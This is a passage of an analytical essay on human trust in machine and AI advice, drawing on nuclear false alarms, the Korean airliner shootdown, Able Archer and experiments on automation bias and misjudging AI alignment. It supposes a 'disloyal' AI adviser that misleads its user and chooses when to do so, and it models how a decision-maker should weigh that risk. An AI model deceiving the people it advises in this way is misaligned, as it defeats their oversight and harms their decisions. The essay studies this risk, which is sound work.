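The four alarms all ended without a war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, all four would still have ended peacefully about 41 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, four peaceful endings rule out only a risk above 53 per cent per alarm. Peaceful endings may also be overrepresented in the historical record, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to record it.

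A decision of this kind went wrong on a smaller scale on 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, when a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane, and when the two aircraft crossed on their radar, they lost the American plane and picked up the airliner. A fighter pilot who followed the airliner reported flashing lights. This gave the controllers a second source of information, as the American officers had in 1979, but it did not make them doubt what they were tracking. The pilot was ordered to fire and shot down the airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

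In November 1983, Soviet forces raised their alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that they feared might be cover for an attack. American warning systems sounded no alarm. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response, and his commander agreed. This was the right decision, but it may have depended on Perroots not knowing how frightened the Soviets were. He wrote later that if he had known then what he found out afterwards, he was uncertain what he would have advised.

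### Giving way to a machine

In June 1980, officers gave weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted. People with far less at stake have done something similar in experiments. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people in a simulation to judge whether targets were enemy fighters or civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their performance became substantially worse.

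Random advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. But the participants didn't know the advice was random, and giving way to a machine is not always a mistake. The table shows how accurate someone who is right 70 per cent of the time without help would be if they never gave way, gave way in six disagreements out of ten, or always gave way.

| Adviser | Never | Six times in ten | Always |
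|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| Random | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| Always reports the reverse of the truth | 70% | 28% | 0% |

A person who is right 70% of the time can lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy by relying too little on an adviser that is always right, and 70 by relying too much on a disloyal one that is always wrong. If those are the only two possibilities and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, deferring to the adviser is better only when the probability that it is loyal is above 0.7. The director's threshold is higher, at 0.961, because one of her two possible mistakes is much worse than the other.

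Horowitz and Kahn (2024) looked for both undue distrust of AI and over-reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security context. Some participants had help from an AI system and others from a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make an agency's staff worse at judging advice if it taught them just enough to lose their caution.

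In both experiments, the advice was useless or imperfect by design, but it didn't come from a system that was trying to mislead people and could choose when to do it. The experiments show that people may defer to advice too easily or not easily enough. They don't show how often a disloyal adviser would succeed.

### Imagining that the machine thinks as you do

A person can also misjudge the adviser before it has given any advice. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, how long to wait for a larger reward and how to treat another person. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose in the same problems if it were told to decide on a human user's behalf. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

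In every problem, the average prediction of the model's choice was substantially closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose what they had chosen. The researchers call the first error anthropomorphic projection and the second self-projection. People projected their own preferences onto other people to a similar degree, but their predictions about people were much more accurate.

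The two errors have separate places in a formula. Let a(ω, θ) be the best action for a person of type θ in problem ω, let E[a] be the average best action across everybody, and let b(ω) be the model's bias, which is how far its choice lies from that average. The person expects the model to choose

ρ × a(ω, θ) + (1 − ρ) × E[a] + r × b(ω).

A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means the person expects the model to share their tastes, and a lower r means they underestimate its bias.

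When users underestimate an AI system's bias, improving the system can leave them worse off. Suppose a user with average tastes can research a decision herself at a total loss of 0.5, counting both her effort and her mistakes. If she delegates the decision to the system, she loses the square of its bias. The bias is 2, but she expects only half of it, so she expects to lose 1 and does the work herself. Then the developer reduces the bias to 1.2. She now expects a bias of 0.6 and a loss of 0.36, so she delegates, but her actual loss is 1.44, nearly three times what it was before the improvement.

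Self-projection can also leave a user with unusual tastes better off than a more typical user, because the unusual user can see that the system isn't like her. If the system has no bias and always makes the choice that suits the average person, a user whose tastes differ from the average by 1 would lose 1 by delegating. If ρ is one half, she expects to lose only 0.25, so she delegates. A user whose tastes differ by 2 expects to lose 1, so she does her own research and loses only 0.5.

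He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience with AI predicted better, or that self-projection varied much with experience. They accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, which would reduce anthropomorphic projection. They expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different tastes who each expect a model to share their own can't all be right.

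Earlier experiments also bear on how people read an adviser's record. Vafa and colleagues showed people how a human or a language model had done on one task, then asked them to guess how well the same performer would do on another. People guessed well for humans but poorly for language models. A director who has seen an AI adviser solve hard engineering problems may therefore assume too quickly that it can also be trusted with easier ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on a task outside the model's abilities, even when the task looked similar to ones it did well. Noti and Chen found that people made better decisions with a system that offered advice only when it was likely to help than with one that always offered it.

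The choices in He and colleagues' experiment were about money, and the model had no hidden aim. But the result gives the director a reason to distrust her estimate of 0.9. If she arrived at it partly by asking what she would do in the adviser's place, some of her confidence rests on what she knows about herself, not the adviser. She could test this by predicting the adviser's answers to routine questions before she reads them. If her predictions match her own preferences more closely than they match the adviser's answers, she should give less weight to her impression of its loyalty.
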